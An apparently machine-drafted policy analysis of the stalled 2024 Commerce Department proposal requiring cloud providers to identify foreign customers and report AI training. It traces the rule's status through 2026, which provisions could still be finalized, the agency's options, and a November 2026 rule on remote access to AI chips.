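The BIS office responsible for the cloud rule did finish other rules before Biden left office. In December 2024, BIS's *Final Rule Formalizes Implementation of ICTS Program Authorities* announced permanent procedures for investigating technology transactions linked to foreign adversaries, replacing an interim rule from January 2021. In January 2025, the office finalized a ban on certain internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology, less than four months after proposing it.

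The car rule now occupies the subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations that was meant for the cloud rule. BIS moved its technology supply chain rules from part 7 to part 791 in mid-2024, then put the car rule in subpart D. The Department could easily put a final cloud rule in another subpart.

BIS's separate rule on quarterly reports from AI developers was also still a proposal when Trump took office.

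### The revocation and the review that followed

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, through Executive Order 14148. He did not revoke the 2021 cyber order, which he had signed. That day, in a separate memorandum, he told agencies not to propose or issue any rule until an official he had appointed had reviewed and approved it.

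On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It required three White House advisers to work with agencies to immediately review everything the government had done under the revoked AI order. They were to identify actions that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where the law allowed.

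At least part of the cloud proposal fell within this review, because the AI order was one of the proposal's two sources. The White House does not appear to have published a list of the actions it reviewed, and the Department does not appear to have announced a decision on the proposal. Revoking an executive order does not automatically withdraw a proposed rule based on it, but it can remove the authority for particular provisions.

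BIS publicly reversed other Biden-era rules. In September 2025, for example, it rescinded export restrictions on civilian firearms and issued a long statement criticizing them. Officials had less reason to spend time withdrawing the cloud proposal, because it cost companies little while it was unfinished, whereas the firearms restrictions were in force and costing exporters money.

In June 2025, Trump amended the 2015 order that declared the national emergency over foreign cyber activity. He again left the 2021 cyber order in place.

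### The rule in the Unified Agenda

The Unified Agenda is the government's list of rules that agencies are working on, usually published twice a year. Each entry has a Regulation Identifier Number (RIN), and the cloud rule's is 0694-AJ35. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) sorts rules into five groups: pre-rulemaking, proposed rules, final rules, long-term actions and completed actions. Long-term actions are those on which the agency expects to do nothing public within twelve months.

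Four editions have appeared since comments closed. The table lists the available evidence on the cloud rule, but none of it shows what stage or target date the Department assigned to the rule in any edition.

| Edition | Posted online | Evidence about the cloud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | July 2024 | Not among the three Commerce rules marked as major. Stage and target date unconfirmed. |
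| Fall 2024 | December 2024 | Stage and target date unconfirmed. |
| Spring 2025 | September 2025 | Stage and target date unconfirmed. |
| 2026 | July 2026 | Missing from a law firm's summary of rules that affect trade. Presence in the full agenda unconfirmed. |

*Inventory of 193 Active Major Rules in the Pipeline*, by Crews, lists the rules that agencies marked as major, those with the largest economic effects, in the Spring 2024 agenda. It includes the supply chain procedures that BIS finished that December, but not the cloud rule. This doesn't show that the Department had dropped the cloud rule, because the agenda also includes many smaller rules. Officials may simply not have expected its costs to reach the top of their own estimate.

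The Fall 2024 edition described the plans of an administration with weeks left in office. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) led with planned export controls on aircraft engines, biological equipment and AI chips. Ten days after Trump took office, the Commerce and Agriculture agendas were still waiting to be printed in the Federal Register (2025), and Agriculture had asked to withdraw its own. Even a firm target date for the cloud rule in that edition would therefore be weak evidence of the new administration's intentions.

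The best available evidence for 2026 is Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, which lists the short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules that affect international trade. The cloud rule is in none of the four groups, which suggests that it may no longer be on the agenda. The law firm might have left it out as a domestic matter, since its requirements would fall on American companies, but this seems less likely because the firm included several other rules from the same BIS program, including ones on data centers and home-office routers.

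Even a target date would not guarantee a final rule by then. In 2024, BIS planned to issue final versions of its controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing by that summer and fall, according to Fenwick's *Access Control and Emerging Tech Remain Top Priorities in BIS Regulatory Agenda* (2024). Two years later, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg still listed final rules on both subjects as expected within the next year.

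### What the 2026 records show

#### The renewed emergency

A national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Trump renewed the emergency over malicious cyber activity in a notice dated 24 March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It will last until 1 April 2027 unless he ends it sooner or renews it again.

In the notice, Trump listed the 2021 cyber order and the 2023 AI order among the additional steps that presidents had taken under the emergency. He added that he had revoked the AI order but did not say the same of the cyber order, which supports the view that the cyber order remains in force. The notice is weaker evidence that he plans to use it, because presidents routinely list earlier orders when they renew an emergency, and the cyber order had gone without final regulations for more than five years.

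#### The White House review list

Before an agency publishes a significant rule, it normally sends a draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA publishes a list of the drafts it is reviewing, which is often the first public sign that a rule is about to appear.

OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists four BIS rules under review as of 19 July 2026, concerning Sudan, critical technologies, drones and space exports. None of them has the cloud rule's number.

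But the list goes out of date quickly. In November, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, and the July list had not included that rule under that name. The Department could likewise have sent OIRA a final cloud rule after July, so the list is good evidence only for the day OIRA published it.

#### BIS's announcements

As of 5 December 2026, BIS's *News and Updates* showed no announcement since at least July 2025 about finishing, revising or withdrawing the cloud rule. The bureau would almost certainly have announced a final rule, since it would have placed new duties on the whole American cloud industry. A withdrawal would be easier to miss, because agencies sometimes drop a proposal by marking it as withdrawn in the Unified Agenda, without a press release.

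#### Independent trackers

Three trackers are consistent with the official records. In February 2026, one had no final rule matched to the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) listed no event after the close of comments when its page was copied in April 2026. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in May. These entries are weak evidence, because a tracker entry can stay unchanged for years when nobody checks it.

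### Why no final rule has appeared

The Department does not appear to have explained the delay publicly, so any explanation of it is inference. The documented facts are that nobody set a deadline for a final rule, the White House treated the published proposal as finished work, and Trump revoked one of the two orders behind the proposal.

Lack of time is the simplest explanation for why the Department did not issue a final rule under Biden. An agency must respond to significant comments before it issues a final rule, and the Department had hundreds of them. They included a serious argument that the AI training reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, and detailed criticism of the cost estimate. The Department also had to decide which AI models the reports would cover.

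The rule's history supports this explanation. After comments on the 2021 advance notice closed, the Department took 27 months to publish the proposal, though it had only 21 comments to consider. Biden left office less than nine months after comments on the proposal closed. At the earlier pace, the final rule would have appeared in July 2026.

But time can't be the whole explanation, since the same office finished the car rule in under four months. Officials evidently could move quickly on a rule they considered urgent. The car rule may also have been easier to finish, because it covered a much narrower set of products and did not require companies to collect personal data from foreign customers.

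Officials may also have worried that Congress would overturn a final cloud rule issued in late 2024. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can overturn rules that an agency issued late in the previous one, and the agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. But BIS finished the car rule in January 2025 despite this risk, and there is no sign that the risk was why it didn't finish the cloud rule.

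The delay since January 2025 is harder to explain. The revocation and the review of AI actions gave the Department good reason to stop work on the training reports, but much less reason to stop work on the identity checks, which come from Trump's 2021 order. The Department could have separated the two, as several industry groups had asked.

The whole program may have slowed down. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed six other unfinished rules on technology supply chains in the 2026 agenda, including ones on drones, large connected vehicles, routers and data centers, and all six were long-term actions. Most concern technology from foreign adversaries, which has been a higher political priority than checking the identity of ordinary cloud customers. If the office expected no progress on those rules within a year, it is unsurprising that the cloud rule wasn't moving either.

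Industry opposition probably mattered too, because most of the organizations that published comments wanted the rule narrowed, delayed or dropped. An administration that promised to cut regulation would have had little to gain from reviving it. No official has given this as the reason, however.

### How to check the rule's current status

The Federal Register is the first place to check for changes, because a final rule must appear there. The other records can show earlier signs of activity or a withdrawal the Department never announced.

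1. **Federal Register:** Search for RIN 0694-AJ35 and for the opening words of the title, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The 2024 proposal is document 2024-01580. Look for a later document labelled as a final rule, a proposed rule or a withdrawal. The title alone also brings up the 2021 cyber order and the advance notice.
2. **The comment docket:** Open docket DOC-2021-0007 on the government's regulations site and sort the documents by date. A reopened comment period would appear here as well as in the Federal Register.
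3. **OIRA's review list:** Search the current list for the RIN, then search the list of recently completed reviews. A draft that has just left OIRA may appear in the Federal Register within days.
4. **The Unified Agenda:** Open the rule's entry in the latest edition and check its stage, its timetable and whether the Department has marked it as withdrawn.

The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, links to the agenda's online entries. Each link combines a code for the edition with the rule's RIN. The code for the 2026 edition is 202510, which looks like a date in 2025. Replacing the RIN in one of these links with 0694-AJ35 should bring up the cloud rule's entry, if it has one. Earlier editions use the codes 202404, 202410 and 202504.

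The printed agenda is less useful because it can omit rules that are in the online one. The Department of Commerce published its 2026 agenda in the Federal Register on 14 August, but the printed entries cover only older rules due for review and rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses.

A missing entry online would be stronger evidence that the Department had dropped the rule, but it would not be a formal withdrawal. The Department could restore the entry in a later edition or start again under a new RIN, as it did between the 2021 notice and the 2024 proposal. Searching for "Infrastructure as a Service" as well as the old RIN would help find a replacement rule.

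## Working out which parts could still be made final

The Department can use the President's powers under IEEPA only while a presidential order delegates them. The parts of the proposed rule that carry out the 2021 cyber order still have that authority. The AI training reports lost it when Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, and the checks on foreign resellers fall somewhere between the two.

### Which order supports each provision

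The 2021 cyber order appears to be intact. Biden listed it among the amendments to the 2015 emergency order when he notified Congress of a new cybersecurity order four days before leaving office (White House, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025). The new order changed the criteria for Treasury sanctions but not the customer identification duties. Trump also listed the 2021 order when he renewed the emergency in March 2026, and no later order seems to have amended or revoked it.

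The second column of the table mostly follows the preamble, where the Bureau of Industry and Security linked the main duties to one order or the other. The third column is inference, because the Department doesn't appear to have published its own view of which parts survived.

| Provision | Source | Could the Department still make it final? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification (7.302) | 2021 order, section 1 | Yes |
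| Foreign resellers' identification programs (7.303) | 2023 order, section 4.2(d), and perhaps the 2021 order | Doubtful |
| Certification and inspection (7.304 and 7.305) | Neither order mentions them, but they help enforce the identification duties | Yes, for providers' own programs |
| Exemptions (7.306) | 2021 order, section 1(c) | Yes |
| Special measures (7.307) | 2021 order, section 2 | Yes |
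| AI training reports (7.308) | 2023 order, section 4.2(c) | Not without a new order |
| Prohibitions and penalties (7.309) | IEEPA | Yes, for whichever duties survive |

Some AI provisions would remain if the Department deleted section 7.308. The certification form covers how a provider detects AI training, section 7.305 makes such training a factor in inspections, and one of the prohibitions concerns resellers that don't report it. The Department would have to delete these too or justify them another way.

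The proposal's formal authority line cites the 2021 order but not the 2023 one. This doesn't give the training reports a legal basis, because an authority line only identifies power an agency already has. The 2021 order covers who holds an account and what records the provider keeps. It doesn't mention AI or reporting on what customers do with the provider's machines.

### Whether the 2021 order could support reseller checks

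The best argument for keeping section 7.303 depends on the word "sub-lessee" in the 2021 order. The order requires the regulations to set out how to verify any foreign person acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee" of the provider's products. A sub-lessee rents from someone who is already renting, which describes a foreign reseller's customer quite well. A US provider has no direct contact with that customer, so requiring the reseller to do the check would be a sensible way to carry out the order.

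There are good arguments on the other side. The order's main duty is to verify a foreign person who "obtains an Account", and a reseller's customer may have an account only with the reseller. The order also defines "reseller accounts" and mentions them among the factors for special measures, so its drafters had resellers in mind but did not write a separate duty for them. Biden then wrote that duty into the 2023 order, which suggests his officials thought the earlier one was unclear or insufficient.

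A court might defer to the Department's reading of an executive order it administers, as the Supreme Court did for the Interior Department in *Udall v. Tallman* (1965). But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so the Department could expect no such deference on whether IEEPA allows the checks.

The reseller checks are therefore defensible but risky. Requiring resellers to identify their customers is probably the least risky part, because it closely follows the sub-lessee wording. The duty to drop a reseller within 30 days is riskier, because it has no obvious source in the 2021 order. The Department could state in a final rule that section 7.303 is severable, meaning that the rest of the rule should survive if a court strikes that section down. Trump could also remove most of the doubt with a short order restoring the reseller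 duty.

Without section 7.303, a US provider would still have to identify the reseller, and the Secretary could still impose a special measure on it, but nobody would have to identify the reseller's customers.

### What the Department could do with the proposal

#### Finalize the surviving parts

The Department would have to answer significant comments, revise its cost analysis and send the draft to OIRA. A January 2025 order from Trump also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. It exempts rules on national security functions, which would probably include the cloud rule.

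A final rule may differ from the proposed rule if it is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that interested people could have foreseen the change and commented on it. Dropping part of a proposal usually passes this test. The Labor Department, for example, proposed extending wage protections to some home-care workers, then decided against it. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court found that decision reasonably foreseeable because an agency may always choose not to adopt what it proposes.

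Adding something new to a final rule is harder. In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), the Agriculture Department had proposed to keep flavored milk in a food program for mothers and young children. Its final rule removed the milk, and a federal appeals court ordered a new round of comments because nothing in the proposal suggested the change.

By these standards, the Department could probably drop the AI reports, exclude content delivery networks or allow limited access while a check is under way, because it raised all of these subjects in the proposal. It could probably also exempt small providers, because it discussed and rejected that alternative. Covering domain name registrars, as copyright holders wanted, would be much closer to the flavored milk case, because the preamble expressly left registration out.

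The age of the comments is a separate problem, because a record can become too old to support a decision. In *Mobil Oil v. EPA* (1994), an appeals court suggested that an agency reissuing a rule might not need new comments if the original record was "still fresh". The case wasn't about a slow proposal, so it is only a rough guide. No statute sets an expiry date for a comment record, and the Treasury finished its ban on Iranian banks' correspondent accounts eight years after proposing it.

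The comments on the identification rules will be almost three years old by early 2027. Much of what they cover hasn't changed, such as the meaning of "predefined" software or the difficulty of tracing a company's owners. The cost estimate is a weaker basis for a final rule, because the Department would need newer company counts and better figures on accounts. Courts generally expect an agency to disclose the important data behind a rule while the public can still comment on it.

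The Department could deal with this by reopening comments for a month or two on the new figures and its revised text. That would be slower than going straight to a final rule, but much safer.

Commerce might try to skip public comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a "foreign affairs function". The Treasury often relies on this exemption for sanctions. The argument would be weaker here because most of the duties fall on American companies, and the 2021 executive order itself requires the Secretary to propose the regulations for notice and comment.

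#### Propose the rule again

A new proposal would let the Department correct the many places where the preamble and regulatory text conflict. It could also cover subjects that the first proposal excluded, or justify the reseller checks more fully. The Department would have to take and answer another round of comments, so a final rule would be unlikely within a year. The new proposal could include AI training reports only if a President issued a new order authorizing them, and the Stored Communications Act objection would still apply.

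This is the best course if officials want a substantially different rule. If they mainly want to remove the AI parts and fix the drafting, reopening the existing docket should be enough.

#### Withdraw it

The Department can withdraw a proposal without asking for comments, normally by publishing a notice with its reasons. Courts sometimes review those reasons. In *United Mine Workers v. Department of Labor* (2004), an appeals court found that the mine safety agency had not adequately explained why it withdrew a long-pending air quality proposal.

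The revocation of the AI order would be a good reason to withdraw the training-report rules, but the Department would need another reason, such as cost or doubtful effectiveness, to withdraw the identification rules. Withdrawal would also leave the 2021 order in force. The Department could say that it met the order's literal command by *proposing* regulations, but the identification duties would remain unfinished unless the President revoked the order.

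#### Leave it pending

This option requires no action. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay only if the law requires a specific action. The 2021 order sets no date for a final rule and, like most executive orders, creates no rights that private parties can enforce. A lawsuit to force the Department to finish the rule would therefore probably fail.

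Leaving the proposal pending places little burden on providers for now, but it makes planning harder. A company that builds an identification system today can't know which version of the rule, if any, it will have to follow.

### The 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

While the cloud proposal was pending, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also issued that proposal, brought another rule on rented computing into force on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for not taking comments first. That act exempts export control rules from the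 usual comment procedure, while IEEPA has no such general exemption.

The rule's origin was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. With that backing, the Commerce Department could evidently regulate rented computing quickly, so the subject alone doesn't explain why the 2024 proposal has stalled.

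#### Whom it covers

The rule restricts the export of advanced chips and servers according to who will use them remotely. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the equipment will go to a data center providing a significant volume of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

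Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wiley, the bureau had given the opinion in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls do not cover rented computing. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position without overturning it entirely. The license applies to the chip, and renting the chip to a Chinese company becomes a restricted use.

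The bureau already required a license to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in one of these countries, wherever the company operated. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (June 2026) therefore advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners. The November rule extends the same approach to companies that rent chips.

#### How much computing triggers it

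"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. The threshold is therefore about:

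12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 758 chips

Together, 758 chips have less than 1 percent of the cluster capacity in the 2023 AI order's interim test, and at 40 percent utilization they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule also applies whether or not anyone is training a model, so it covers a Chinese company that only wants to run one.

An operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explained that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work as one system. The rule is less clear about how to count computing across customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble refers in some places to computing for "an entity" and in others for "companies". The difference would matter to a data center that rents 100 chips each to ten unrelated Chinese firms.

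#### What data centers must do

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later begins providing these companies with computing above the threshold, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a license. A data center already doing so when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", which could cut it off from new American chips. Officials will decide applications case by case.

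Data centers must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, checking whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. The bureau's summary of the rule doesn't include a list of identity documents or a retention period like those in the 2024 proposal.

The summary mentions no routine report on these customers either, although officials could learn a good deal from a license application. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports, but they belong to a different part of the rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-headquartered companies are exempt from that requirement if the reports are filed.

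Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, need no license, but data centers may find this exemption hard to apply. A data center that can't see its customers' work may have to take a customer's word that it is using 5,000 chips to select advertisements. Cloud companies raised the same difficulty about the AI training reports.

### One customer under both rules

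Suppose a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company wants to rent 1,000 H100 chips. The chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million, which is over the threshold.

It first approaches a Malaysian company that owns a data center in Johor. The 2024 proposal would not apply, because the seller isn't a U.S. person and the servers are neither American-owned nor in the United States. Under the November rule, the data center would need a license because the customer's parent is headquartered in China.

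The subsidiary then tries an American provider with the same chips in Virginia. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have to verify the subsidiary's identity, look for its beneficial owners and keep the records. The provider could then rent it the chips without asking the government. It would not have to file a training report under the 2023 order's interim test, because 1,000 chips have about 1 percent of the computing capacity that test requires.

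The November rule probably wouldn't apply in Virginia. It controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a *foreign* country. A chip sold and used inside the United States hasn't gone through any of these. The bureau's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". On this reading, a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia that it could rent in Malaysia only from a licensed data center. However, the preamble refers to data centers "wherever located", and Stan described the license as covering any data center anywhere.

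| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US persons selling IaaS that is American-owned or operated in the United States | Exporters of advanced chips, and the owners or operators of data centers abroad |
| Which customers | Foreign persons from any country | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| What triggers it | Opening an account of any size | Access to more than 12 million TPP |
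| Main duty | Identify the customer and keep records, with a report for some AI training | Check the customer's ownership and obtain a license |
| Can officials refuse? | Only by imposing a special measure | Yes, by denying the license |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Proposed | In force |

Both rules would apply if the American provider itself owned the data center in Johor. It would have to identify the subsidiary and also obtain a license, because the exception for American-headquartered companies applies only to the separate five-country requirement.

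The November rule addresses Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad more directly than the AI training reports would have. But it does almost nothing about the problem behind the 2021 order. A hacker in any country can still rent a $5 server in Virginia under a false name, and the rule doesn't require the provider to verify the customer's identity.
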